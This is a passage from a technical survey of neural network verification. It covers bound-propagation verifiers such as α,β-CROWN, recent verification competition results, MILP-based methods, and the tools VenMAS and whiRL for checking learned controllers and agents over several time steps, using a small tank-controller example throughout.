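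CROWN, a method from 2018, does this by working backwards from the output. It replaces each undecided neuron with one linear bound. Where it needs an upper bound on y, it uses the top side of the triangle. Where it needs a lower bound, it uses y ≥ αz for some slope α between 0 and 1. Layer by layer, the output bound becomes a linear function of the input, whose maximum over a box is easy to read off. In the tank controller, neuron 1 needs an upper bound and neuron 2 a lower one, so

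v ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5).

| Slope α | Bound on v | Largest value for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5x + 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −0.5x + 1 | 1.5 |

The slope α is the share of weight given to y₂ ≥ x − 0.5, with the rest given to y₂ ≥ 0. At α = 0.5, the result equals that of the linear program. α-CROWN improves an initial choice of slopes by gradient steps, the technique used to train neural networks.

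Splits cause a difficulty for this method. In the case x ≤ 0.5, CROWN can use the fact that neuron 2 is inactive and set y₂ = 0. But it then maximises (x + 1)/2 over the whole input range and gets 1, at x = 1, a point outside the case. β-CROWN adds the missing constraint with a multiplier β ≥ 0:

v ≤ (x + 1)/2 + β(0.5 − x).

The added term is never negative within the case, so the bound remains valid, and β = 0.5 lowers it from 1 to 0.75. In the tank example, we could instead cut the input range at 0.5. But in a larger network, a split usually restricts a weighted sum several layers deep, and no box of inputs expresses that restriction exactly. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that only the split neurons need a multiplier.

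The multipliers can also show that a case contains no inputs. If neuron 1 is inactive and neuron 2 active, then x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. With multiplier 1 + t on the second constraint and t on the first, the bound on v is −0.5t. This falls below any number as t grows, which proves the case empty. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier bound propagation methods missed many such cases, and verifiers built on them were incomplete unless they added a check that takes a lot of computation.

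### Why this suits graphics processors

A graphics processor is fast when it can apply the same arithmetic to large blocks of numbers at once. Bound propagation consists mostly of multiplying matrices, one layer after another, and the sequence of operations is the same for every open case, so a verifier can process a large batch of cases together. In the simplex algorithm, by contrast, each adjustment depends on the result of the last, and different cases need different sequences of adjustments.

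Bound propagation can also stop early. Any slopes in the allowed range and any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so a verifier can take a few gradient steps and move on to the next split. An LP solver that works on the original program and stops early may have only a point that satisfies the constraints, which doesn't give an upper bound on the maximum.

The number of linear programs is another problem. Tight triangles need tight ranges for the hidden neurons, and computing each range by linear programming takes two more optimisations. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a practical network may require millions of these. Verifiers based on linear programming therefore usually compute the ranges once, by a method that takes less computation, and leave them fixed. β-CROWN can keep improving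 them along with the final bound, which is why its bounds are often tighter than those of a typical LP verifier. Wang and colleagues report that branch-and-bound with β-CROWN was up to 1,000 times as fast as the LP-based version on a standard set of CIFAR-10 problems.

### A limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

Faster methods are still limited by the looseness of the triangle relaxation. Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of verifiers, including CROWN and several methods that start from a dual problem, all solve relaxations of the same type, in which each activation function has its own convex constraints. None of these verifiers can give tighter bounds than the tightest relaxation of that type, which for ReLU networks uses the triangle at every neuron. Salman and colleagues also proved that taking the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem gives the same bound as this tightest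 relaxation.

To measure the room for improvement left below the limit, they then solved the tightest relaxation exactly for MNIST and CIFAR-10 image classifiers, in experiments that took more than 22 CPU-years. The relaxation gives a lower bound on the smallest change to an image that alters its label, and an attack that searches for misclassified images gives an upper bound. The exact relaxation was only slightly better than a fast approximation to it, and the upper bounds were consistently 1.5 to 5 times the lower ones. Weak attacks could explain part of this gap, but better attacks would not close it, because the relaxation also fell well short when compared with exact MILP answers.

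For the tank controller, the linear program loses precision by treating each triangle separately. It reaches 0.75 at x = 0.5, y₁ = 0.75 and y₂ = 0, which satisfies each triangle. The smallest convex set containing all the combinations of x, y₁ and y₂ that the network can produce would give a bound of exactly 0.5, because every such combination satisfies the linear constraint v ≤ 0.5. However, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) observes, computing the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than the original verification problem.

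That paper gets past the barrier while still treating one neuron at a time. It relaxes the neuron's output as a function of all its inputs, whereas the triangle relaxation uses only their weighted sum z. Another approach is semidefinite programming, which replaces the linear constraints with constraints on a matrix of products of variables. Its bounds are usually tighter but take a lot of computation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, β-CROWN with splitting verified more images than a semidefinite method, in about a thousandth of the time. *(DNN)^2* (Rosen, 2026) also requires the entries of this matrix to be non-negative, which gives bounds consistently tighter than the standard semidefinite ones and often equal to the exact answer. So far, though, the top verifiers in the annual competition use splitting to get past the barrier.

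### What the competitions show

MILP was still a leading method when the competition began in 2020. There was no ranking that year, but SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London, reported that its MILP-based verifier Venus was among the top performers on several benchmarks.

Kaulen and colleagues conclude from the 2025 competition that the best tools are converging on bound propagation with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. The organisers ran 16 regular benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the participants, and nine others in an extended track. Each tool ran on rented machines of equal cost, with or without a graphics processor, and the time limits within a benchmark totalled at most six hours. A correct answer earned the same points however long it took. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points, and the other tools' scores were scaled accordingly.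 α,β-CROWN came first with 1,566.9 of 1,600 possible points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4.

The 2026 edition had 24 regular benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, with 2,344.0 of 2,400 points, and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances. A newcomer called Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

In the table below, a *zonotope* is a set made by adding line segments to a centre point. A *star set* is a linear image of a set described by linear constraints, so linear programming can find the range of each coordinate.

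| Tool | 2025 | 2026 | Main method | LP or MILP solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | Bound propagation, branch-and-bound | Gurobi, for MILPs on smaller networks |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | Bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, branch-and-bound | Gurobi, for MILPs |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | Zonotopes, branch-and-bound | None named |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | Clause learning with bounds on the network | Gurobi, for LPs |
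| NNV | 5 | 5 | Star sets | LPs, solver not named |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | Zonotopes, splitting | None named |
| Bright | – | 7 | Bound propagation, branch-and-bound | Gurobi, for MILPs on some cases |
| n2v | – | 8 | Star sets, zonotopes | HiGHS, for LPs |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 | Star sets | GLPK or Gurobi, for LPs |

Linear and integer programming thus survive inside most of these tools, but mainly as a component for cases that cheaper bounds leave open.

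The 2026 entry SuperSimple gives a rough idea of what splitting contributes. This deliberately minimal verifier searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once, without branch-and-bound. Ladner and colleagues report that it found 1,007 violations, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, which may explain part of the difference.

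Old benchmarks have become easy. On the ACAS Xu networks, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. Three tools also solved every instance of *cersyve*, a benchmark closer to systems verification. Each *cersyve* network combines a controller, a model of the controlled system and a learned safety certificate. The verifier has to prove, over a whole range of states, that the set defined by the certificate respects the safety constraints and that no step leaves that set.

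Harder instances still exist. One new benchmark in 2026 consists of image classifiers trained specifically to be robust. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness properties of these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. The benchmark samples 60 properties, favoring difficult ones, and the competition winner settled 38 of them.

### NeuralSAT: learning from failed cases

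When plain branch-and-bound closes a case, it keeps no record of why the case failed. SAT solvers, which decide whether a formula of true-or-false variables has a solution, have long kept such a record through conflict-driven clause learning. When a partial assignment leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies which choices caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination in the rest of the search.

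NeuralSAT applies the technique to networks. Its logical part treats "this neuron is active" as a true-or-false variable, and its arithmetic part uses bounds on the network to check whether any input fits the choices made so far. Suppose it tries "neuron 1 inactive, neuron 2 active" in the tank controller. The bounds show that no input fits this case, so NeuralSAT can record the clause "neuron 1 is active or neuron 2 is inactive". From then on, whenever it sets neuron 2 to active, it can set neuron 1 to active without computing bounds again. This saves almost nothing with two neurons, but in a large network one clause can remove an enormous number of cases.

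Reluplex also traced conflicts back to the splits that caused them, but it used simplex for the arithmetic. NeuralSAT keeps the logical search and replaces most of the arithmetic with bounds computed on a graphics processor. Its developers, Duong and Nguyen, stress that it needs no tuning for individual benchmarks, which makes its second place in 2025 more impressive. It was less reliable in 2026, when the organisers counted 94 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one for the winner.

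### Partial MILP: exact only where it matters

The competition may make branch-and-bound look better than it is. Liao and colleagues argue that it has concentrated on instances that tools can solve within tens of seconds, and that developers have optimised for these. They tested α,β-CROWN on six networks that had not been trained with verification in mind. On the smallest, a digit classifier with 500 ReLUs, it verified 33% of the images when limited to 10 seconds per image and 40% when limited to 2,000. Attacks had found counterexamples for only about a tenth of the images, so about half remained undecided even with the longer limit. Each unsuccessful split doubles the number of cases, so 200 times as much time allows only seven or eight further levels of splitting.

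The exact methods of the previous section did no better. With a limit of 10,000 seconds on the same network, a full MILP encoding verified 40% of the images and Marabou verified 28%. Size again did not reliably predict how hard a network was to verify. α,β-CROWN decided every image on a network with 107,496 ReLUs, in about two seconds per image, because the network's developers had trained it to be easy to verify.

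Liao and colleagues therefore return to MILP but give binary variables to only a few neurons and use the triangle relaxation for the rest. They go through the network layer by layer, solving a small MILP of this kind to bound each neuron. Solving time grows exponentially only with the number of binary variables, and the problems within a layer can be solved in parallel.

The difficulty is choosing which neurons get binary variables. Liao and colleagues do this by comparing the linear program's solution with the true neuron outputs. In the tank controller, the solution is x = 0.5, y₁ = 0.75, y₂ = 0, while the true outputs at x = 0.5 are 0.5 and 0. Neuron 1 is off by 0.25 and neuron 2 is exactly right, so neuron 1 should get the binary variable. That lowers the bound to 0.5, whereas a binary variable for neuron 2 alone leaves it at 0.75. Their *solution-aware* score uses a single LP solution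 to estimate how much the bound would improve if a given neuron became exact. They prove that the score never underestimates this improvement, so a neuron with a low score can safely stay relaxed. To reach the same accuracy, their method needs about a sixth as many binary variables as an earlier one that chose neurons by their outgoing weights.

Their complete tool, Hybrid MILP, first runs α,β-CROWN with a short time limit and passes only the undecided images to the partial MILPs. On the six networks, α,β-CROWN alone left 20% to 58% of the images undecided after up to 2,000 seconds each. Hybrid MILP left 8% to 15% undecided and took an average of 46 to about 420 seconds per image. The largest of these networks has 16,634 ReLUs and more than two million parameters. The partial MILPs can prove a property, but they can't decide every image because most neurons stay relaxed.

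## Neural agents checked against branching-time logic: VenMAS

Most verifiers in the competitions check properties of a single evaluation of a network. A group at Imperial College London has instead applied the mixed-integer encoding to networks that repeatedly act on their environment. Its tool VenMAS checks these closed-loop systems against branching-time properties, which can specify whether something happens on all paths or on at least one.

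### From a single network to a closed loop

The work began with Maganti's 2017 student report, *Verification of feed-forward ReLU neural networks*. Maganti joined a controller network and a model of its environment into a "network system" and wrote one step of this system as linear constraints with switches. Copying these constraints n times would describe n steps exactly, but Maganti expected this to be too slow. Maganti instead computed the states after one step, enclosed them in a simple shape, and started the next step from that shape. In two dimensions, the shape is a rectangle with its corners cut off.

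Such a shape also contains states that the system can't reach, so a failed check may be a false alarm, and the algorithm often returns "unknown". But a successful check can cover unlimited time, because if the shape at some step lies inside an earlier one, the system stays within the shapes computed so far. Maganti used this to prove that, from some point on, a controlled pendulum always stays within 90 degrees of upright. The widest range of starting angles ran from 60 degrees on one side to 22.5 degrees on the other, and the proof took 45 seconds.

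Maganti implemented only this one property. As written, the general algorithm for LTL formulas is flawed because it counts a statement as false if any state in the set violates it, and then counts the negation as true. For tank levels x between −1 and 1, it would report that "not x ≥ 0" holds, although this is false at x = 0.5. The pendulum routine avoids this problem because it only tests whether whole shapes lie inside the stable region.

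A year later, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) did make the n copies in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*. Their tool, NSVerify, passes all of them to Gurobi as one problem, so its answer is exact for the system it receives. On a pendulum, each step added about 1,214 constraints and 246 binary variables. Single-step queries showed that the controller could let a pendulum falling to the left speed up past a certain limit, but the mirror-image query on the right had no solution.

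Maganti was right to worry about speed. Queries about the pendulum's angle took 0.06 seconds for one step and between 77 and 150 seconds for eight steps, which cover only 0.4 seconds of motion. The pendulum's equations contain a sine, which Akintunde and colleagues replaced with a trained ReLU network. They suggest measuring such a replacement's error by its average over sample points, but an average doesn't limit the error at any one point. The results are therefore exact for the approximated pendulum but not for the real one.

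In both of these models, each state has exactly one successor. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian et al., 2019) extended the method to recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, and to a simplified LTL over a limited number of steps. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva et al., 2020) added branching. VenMAS is the later version of that paper's tool, NANESVerify.

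### The model and bounded CTL

In this model, the agent has no memory and consists of one or more ReLU networks, which can be connected by piecewise-linear operations such as choosing the action with the highest score. The environment has b functions, each of which takes the current state and the agent's action and returns one possible next state. These functions must also be piecewise linear, and linear constraints must describe the initial states. Any of the b next states can follow at each step, and the model assigns no probabilities to them.

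Suppose the tank from the first section can also leak. After the controller drains u(x), the environment may subtract another 0.2, so the next level is either x − u(x) or x − u(x) − 0.2. This gives b = 2 and four paths of two steps from each starting level. A leak of any size between 0 and 0.2 would give infinitely many successors, which the model doesn't allow, so the user would have to choose a few sample values instead.

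Bounded CTL has the following formulas:

- An atom is a strict linear inequality on the state, such as x > −1.3.
- "And" and "or" join two formulas.
- AX φ means that φ holds in all next states.
- EX φ means that φ holds in some next state.

Nesting these operators gives statements about several steps. If p stands for x > −1.3, then "on all paths, x stays above −1.3 for the next two steps" is AX(p and AX p). Every formula covers only a fixed number of steps, so bounded CTL can't express unbounded "always" or "eventually".

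The logic doesn't need a symbol for "not". To negate a formula, one swaps "and" with "or" and AX with EX, and negates each inequality. The negation of AX(p and AX p) is therefore EX(q or EX q), where q stands for x ≤ −1.3. The tool passes the negated formula to a MILP solver, which accepts ≤ and ≥ but not < and >, so the original formula has to use strict inequalities.

### The translation, rule by rule

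VenMAS searches for a counterexample, which is an initial state that satisfies the negated formula. Any solution also contains a path that shows why the property fails.

Let Cᵢ(x, y) be the constraints under which y is the i-th successor of x. They contain a copy of the network in the big-M encoding, together with constraints for the i-th environment function. Each part of the formula then adds constraints on a state x:

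| Part of the formula | What the translation adds |
|---|---|
| Atom | The inequality itself |
| φ and ψ | The constraints for φ and those for ψ, both on x |
| φ or ψ | A binary variable that switches on either the constraints for φ or those for ψ |
| EX φ | One new state y, b binary variables of which exactly one is 1, the constraints Cᵢ(x, y) for the chosen i, and one copy of the constraints for φ, on y |
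| AX φ | New states y₁ to y_b, all the constraints Cᵢ(x, yᵢ), and a separate copy of the constraints for φ on each yᵢ |

The rule for EX uses one copy of φ because the solver follows only one successor. The rule for AX uses b copies, so nesting it k levels deep can produce bᵏ copies. Without AX, the size of the MILP grows only in proportion to k and b. Negation turns AX into EX, so properties that use only "on all paths" can be negated to get this smaller translation.

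### The leaking tank

Does the level stay above −1.3 on all paths? We first check one step. Let v₀ be the amount that the controller drains at level x₀. Because there are only two successors, a single binary variable e₀ can represent the leak:

- −1 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1
- x₁ = x₀ − v₀ − 0.2e₀
- x₁ ≤ −1.3
- the big-M constraints that make v₀ the output of the network at x₀

The lowest possible x₁ is −1.2, reached from x₀ = −1 with a leak. The constraints have no solution, so the property holds for one step.

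For the second step, we drop x₁ ≤ −1.3 and add x₂ = x₁ − v₁ − 0.2e₁, x₂ ≤ −1.3 and a second copy of the network. The four choices of e₀ and e₁ are the four paths:

| Leak at step 1 | Leak at step 2 | Lowest x₂ | Can x₂ be −1.3 or lower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | −1 | No |
| No | Yes | −1.2 | No |
| Yes | No | −1.2 | No |
| Yes | Yes | −1.4 | Yes |

The property fails at the second step on one of the four paths. A counterexample can start at any level from −1 to −0.9, and the solver returns one such level together with the two leaks.

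A property with "on some path" needs the AX rule. For example, EX(x > −1.1) requires every starting level to have at least one successor above −1.1. Its negation, AX(x ≤ −1.1), requires both successors of some starting level to be at or below −1.1. The successor without a leak is never below −1, so the constraints have no solution and the property holds. AX(x > −1.1) is false because a leak can take the level to −1.2.

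### One large MILP or many small ones

The translation above produces one MILP, in which the solver chooses both the environment's moves and the states of the neurons. Akintunde and colleagues call this the monolithic encoding. Their compositional encoding creates a separate MILP for each way of resolving the "or" and EX parts of the formula. In the tank example, this gives four smaller problems, one for each row of the table.

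A computer can solve the small problems in parallel and stop as soon as one has a solution. The tool runs eight solver processes by default. It can also discard a problem without calling the solver if the bounds on the final state contradict the formula. In the tank example, exact bounds would rule out three of the four paths this way. The disadvantage is that the number of problems grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three successors per step, there are 729 paths after six steps and 59,049 after ten.

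The two encodings also differ in the bounds they can use. In a small MILP, the environment's moves are fixed, so the tool can compute separate bounds for each successor. The large MILP doesn't fix them, so its bounds on the next state must cover all b successors. If the successors are far apart, these bounds become loose, which slows the solver.

### Why the number of steps needs a limit

Without a limit, no algorithm can decide every such problem. Akintunde and colleagues prove this by building a system that simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine and input, whether the machine eventually halts.

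The imitation uses four numbers: the machine's internal state, the symbol under its head, and two decimal fractions for the tape to the left and right. The symbols are 0, 1 and 2, and the first digit of each fraction is the symbol nearest to the head. Suppose the left fraction is 0.12 and the right fraction is 0.21. If the machine writes a 1 and moves right, then:

- the new left fraction is (1 + 0.12)/10 = 0.112
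- the new symbol under the head is 2, the first digit of 0.21
- the new right fraction is 10 × 0.21 − 2 = 0.1

ReLU networks cannot compute sudden jumps, but they can read off a digit without one. Since no digit exceeds 2, ten times such a fraction is always less than 0.23 above a whole number. A network can output exactly 0, 1 or 2 on these values and rise gradually in the gaps between them. Each step of the machine is then piecewise linear, and the statement "on all paths, the system eventually reaches the halting state" is true exactly when the machine halts.

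The problem is undecidable even without branching, since this system has one initial state and one path. The environment can do all the computation while the agent's network outputs a constant, or the network can do it while the environment copies its output. The proof needs numbers with unlimited digits. A computer that uses floating-point numbers has only finitely many states, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it, but there are usually far too many states to examine one by one.

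With a step limit, the problem is decidable because the translation always produces a finite MILP. Its difficulty depends on the kind of formula. For bounded safety ("on all paths, every state is safe for k steps"), a violation consists of an initial state and k moves by the environment, which can be checked in polynomial time by running the system. Akintunde and colleagues show that this problem is coNP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems whose violations can be checked in polynomial time. Proving a linear property of one evaluation of a ReLU network is also coNP-complete, so adding an environment and k steps doesn't put the problem in a harder complexity class, although it makes the MILP larger.

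Formulas that mix "on all paths" with "on some path" are harder to check because they can encode statements such as "for every value of a there is a value of b such that, for every value of c, ... this logical formula is true". The environment sets one variable to 0 or 1 at each step, with AX standing for "for every" and EX for "there is". Once all the variables have values, the network evaluates the formula. Deciding whether such statements are true is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, so checking bounded CTL is PSpace-hard.

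The known upper bound is coNExpTime, the class of problems in which violations have certificates that can be checked in exponential time. This bound follows from the size of the MILP, which can grow exponentially when the negated formula contains AX. The exact complexity lies between the lower and upper bounds.

### FrozenLake: an agent on slippery ice

The first test of VenMAS used a small version of FrozenLake, a standard reinforcement learning exercise. An agent starts in one corner of a 3 × 3 grid and tries to reach the opposite corner. The other two corners are holes. Because the ice is slippery, each move can go in the chosen direction or to either side of it, so b = 3. The agent's network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

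VenMAS proved that the agent avoids the holes on all paths for up to ten steps. It also found counterexamples to the stronger property that the agent avoids the holes *and* stands on the goal after exactly k steps. The table gives the times in seconds, with the small MILPs solved one after another:

| Steps | Avoids holes, one MILP | Avoids holes, many MILPs | Reaches goal, one MILP | Reaches goal, many MILPs |
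|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 241 | 1.16 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 3,476 | 10.3 | 8.70 | 0.35 |
| 10 | Over 3,600 | 111 | 31.0 | 0.38 |

The small MILPs do well here because there is only one initial state. Once the environment's moves are fixed, the agent's tile is known exactly, and for the safety property the tool discarded every small problem without running the solver. In the large MILP, each tile has a variable that is 1 if the agent is there and 0 otherwise. After a single move that could end on any of three tiles, three of these variables range from 0 to 1, and the bounds get looser with each further step.

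FrozenLake is a useful test of the tool, but this problem doesn't need a MILP. The network has only nine possible inputs, one for each tile. Running it on all nine gives a graph with nine states, and an ordinary model checker could use this graph to decide the safety property for any number of steps.

### VerticalCAS: advice to a descending aircraft

VerticalCAS can't be reduced to a small graph in this way, because altitudes and speeds are real numbers. It advises a pilot once per second whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It consists of nine ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and each network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The pilot may respond with any acceleration in a given range, but the model allows only three values, such as g/4, 7g/24 and g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A proof therefore doesn't cover the accelerations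 between these values.

In the tests, the pilot is descending at a fixed speed towards the other aircraft, which is 129 to 133 feet below, and 25 seconds remain before the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. The property is that, on all paths, the vertical distance between them is more than 100 feet after exactly k seconds.

At an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the property held for every k up to 10. At 22.5 feet per second, the tool found a violation at k = 3. VerticalCAS advises the pilot to climb every second, and the pilot accelerates upwards at g/4, or 8.05 feet per second squared. The path can be recomputed by hand from a starting distance of 129 feet:

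| Second | Vertical distance (feet) | Vertical speed (feet per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129 | −22.5 |
| 1 | 110.525 | −14.45 |
| 2 | 100.1 | −6.4 |
| 3 | 97.725 | 1.65 |

This violates the specification but isn't a collision, since 22 seconds remain before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. If the pilot keeps accelerating, the distance is back above 100 feet one second later. The property concerns only the state after exactly k seconds, so checking k = 4 alone would miss the violation. One has to check every k or use a formula that requires safety at each step.

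The running times changed dramatically between the two versions of the tool. For the descent at 19.5 feet per second, they were as follows, in seconds, with the small MILPs again solved one after another:

| Steps | NANESVerify, one MILP | NANESVerify, many MILPs | VenMAS, one MILP | VenMAS, many MILPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Over 7,200 | 110 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 6 | Over 7,200 | 2,174 | 0.18 | 1.63 |
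| 10 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.48 | 170 |

In 2020, Akintunde and colleagues concluded that solving many small MILPs in parallel was the best method overall. Parallel processing reduced the time from 2,174 seconds to 797. In VenMAS, solving one large MILP is faster for nearly all initial speeds. VenMAS ran on a slightly faster processor with a newer version of Gurobi, but the main change was in the bounds. VenMAS works out which pieces of advice are possible at each step, leaves out the networks for the rest, and uses the remaining advice to narrow the ranges of the acceleration and the next state. These ranges stay tight even after ten steps, so the large MILP is easy to solve, whereas the method that uses small MILPs still has to create one for each of up to 59,049 paths.

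The improvement doesn't extend to every case. For initial descents of around 40 feet per second, which are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, the large MILP needed up to 1,761 seconds for ten steps. At 43.5 feet per second, it did not finish within the one-hour limit.

Both experiments check only properties of "all paths", which belong to the easier, coNP part of the problem. The version of the compositional method that the developers tested accepts only these properties. The other half of the logic, which concerns "some path", may also be less useful than it seems. Since the agent always reacts to a given state in the same way, "on some path" describes what happens if the *environment* makes favourable moves. A logic of strategies is needed to express what agents can achieve whatever the others do. *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Akintunde,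 Botoeva and colleagues, translates a bounded version of such a logic into constraints in a similar way, for agents that perceive with neural networks but choose their actions with conventional control logic.

### Shallow bugs and the time after the last step

Akintunde and colleagues present their method as a way to find shallow bugs, which are failures that occur within a few steps of the start. They point to experience with bounded model checking, where bugs often appear early. Unlike the enclosing shapes in Maganti's report, the exact encoding doesn't produce false alarms, apart from numerical errors in the solver. Every counterexample is a path the model can follow, which developers can examine or use to retrain the network.

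A successful check proves nothing about the next step. In the leaking tank, the lowest possible level after k steps is −1 − 0.2k. The property "x stays above −3.1" therefore passes a ten-step check, with a minimum of −3, but fails at step 11. However many steps the tool can check, a slow enough leak will take longer than that to cause a failure.

How much this matters depends on the system. A tank may run for years, but an encounter between two aircraft ends, and the VerticalCAS model considers at most 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. The whole encounter could therefore be checked without a proof over unlimited time. The published tests cover only the first 10 of 25 seconds, so they stop 15 seconds before the moment when vertical distance matters most. They are good evidence that the tool can find early violations, but they don't show that VerticalCAS keeps the aircraft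 apart.

Because the problem is undecidable, no method without a step limit can work on every system, but one can still succeed on many. The 2018 paper included a simple method that computes the reachable states until another step adds no new ones. It would never stop on the leaking tank, because the lowest level keeps falling. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) gave a sound algorithm for verifying recurrent agents without a step limit.

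*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presents the most general method from this group so far. The method handles several agents with memory and all of LTL, including formulas without deadlines. Besides unrolling the system step by step, it searches for inductive invariants and for "lassos", paths that return to an earlier state and can then repeat forever. A lasso can refute an "eventually" property, which no finite path can do on its own. In the original tank without leaks, the path that stays at −0.4 is a lasso of one step.

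Hosseini and colleagues also made bounded checks up to ten times as fast as the previous best method. They propagate bounds through the time steps, then use these to fix many of the binary variables before the MILP solver starts. But their method only handles specifications that must hold on all paths, so it doesn't replace bounded CTL for properties that mix "on all paths" with "on some path".

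## Learned controllers in computer networks: whiRL

Computer networks depend on constant small decisions, such as how fast to send data or which job to run next. Hand-written algorithms have traditionally made these decisions, but researchers have also trained neural networks to make them by reinforcement learning, in which the neural network tries out actions and training reinforces those that earn a high reward. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) argued in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* that such controllers are unusually good candidates for formal verification, and built a tool called whiRL to verify them.

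The neural networks are small, with fewer than 400 neurons in nine of the 13 published systems listed in the whiRL paper. Their inputs also have a plain meaning, unlike the pixels of an image, so a condition such as "at least half the packets were lost" is a linear inequality on a single input.

### One query for several time steps

In whiRL, a state of the system is an input to the controller's network. The user supplies the network, bounds on its inputs, the initial states, a transition relation, a property and a number k. whiRL places k copies of the network side by side, which gives one network with k times as many inputs. It then adds constraints so that each copy's input is a state that can follow the previous copy's input. It sends everything as a single query to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex. For the tank controller with k = 3, the query has inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, three copies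 of the two neurons, and the constraints x₂ = x₁ − u(x₁) and x₃ = x₂ − u(x₂).

VenMAS also copies the network, but needs a fixed list of environment functions. whiRL accepts a transition relation built from linear constraints with "and", "or" and "not", so a state can have infinitely many successors. For a leak of any size up to 0.2, the user writes x − u(x) − 0.2 ≤ x′ ≤ x − u(x). On the other hand, whiRL can't mix "on all paths" with "on some path", because it always searches for a single path that violates the property:

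- For a *safety* property ("nothing bad happens"), the path starts in an initial state and at least one of its k states is bad.
- For a *liveness* property ("something good eventually happens"), no state on the path is good and the path loops back to an earlier state.
- For a *bounded liveness* property, no state from some chosen step up to step k is good. The path doesn't have to form a loop.

Bounded liveness is useful for systems with a countdown, such as a video player that tracks how much of the video remains, because their states cannot recur.

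The search for loops also misses some real violations. Suppose a different drain removes half of the water above the mark at each step. A level that starts at 1 then stays positive forever and never repeats. The property "eventually x ≤ 0" fails, but there is no loop to find.

### Congestion control, video streaming and job scheduling

Eliyahu and colleagues tested three controllers. Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet. For each of its last ten decisions, it receives three numbers: how fast the delay is changing, the ratio of the delay to the lowest delay so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets that arrive. A positive output raises the rate and a negative one lowers it. Pensieve chooses the resolution for the next four-second chunk of a video. DeepRM decides which queued job a computing cluster should start, or whether to wait.

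In the Aurora properties, "excellent conditions" means that all ten delay ratios are at most 1.01 and every packet arrives. "Heavy loss" means that the delay ratios are within the same limit, but the sender sends at least twice as many packets as arrive.

| Controller | Required behaviour | Result | Depth k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: eventually change the rate | No violation found | Up to 10 | Seconds |
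| Aurora | Excellent conditions: eventually raise the rate | Violated | 2 | Seconds |
| Aurora | Heavy loss: lower the rate at once | Violated | 1 | Seconds |
| Aurora | Heavy loss: eventually lower the rate | No violation found | Up to 8 | Seconds to hours |
| Pensieve | Fast downloads: eventually leave the lowest resolution | Violated | Each k from 2 to 8 | Seconds to about an hour |
| Pensieve | Slow downloads: eventually choose the lowest resolution | No violation found | 2 to 8 | Seconds to about an hour |
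| DeepRM | Cluster full, five small jobs queued: wait | Violated | 1 | Seconds |
| DeepRM | Cluster full, five large jobs queued: wait | Violated | 1 | Seconds |

In the violation at depth 2, network conditions stay excellent while Aurora keeps lowering its sending rate until it reaches the minimum. Each Pensieve counterexample is a complete video of 12 to 36 seconds in which every chunk after the first arrives in the lowest resolution, although the connection could have carried more. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that this happens because training penalised interruptions heavily. The search for the fourth Aurora property exceeded the 24-hour limit at depths 9 and 10.

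They also tested whether DeepRM starts a job when there is room for it. One such property held and another failed, but their account doesn't make clear which, because it names one as the property that held and then describes the other.

The results at k = 1 use a single copy of the network, so they are open-loop. They also all concern modified controllers. Aurora's original network used a smooth activation function that Marabou didn't support, so Eliyahu and colleagues retrained it with ReLUs. Pensieve and DeepRM originally sampled actions from a probability distribution, but the tested versions always take the most likely action.

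### Induction: from k steps to unlimited time

When whiRL finds no violation, the result holds only for the depths it searched. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presents whiRL 2.0, which removes this limit for some properties by adding a form of induction.

The simplest case is the one-step check of an inductive invariant, such as [−1, 1] for the tank. The solver query combines the constraint −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, one copy of the network, the step x′ = x − u(x), and the condition that x′ lies outside [−1, 1]. The query has no solution because the next level always lies in [−1, 0.5], so the bound holds at every step.

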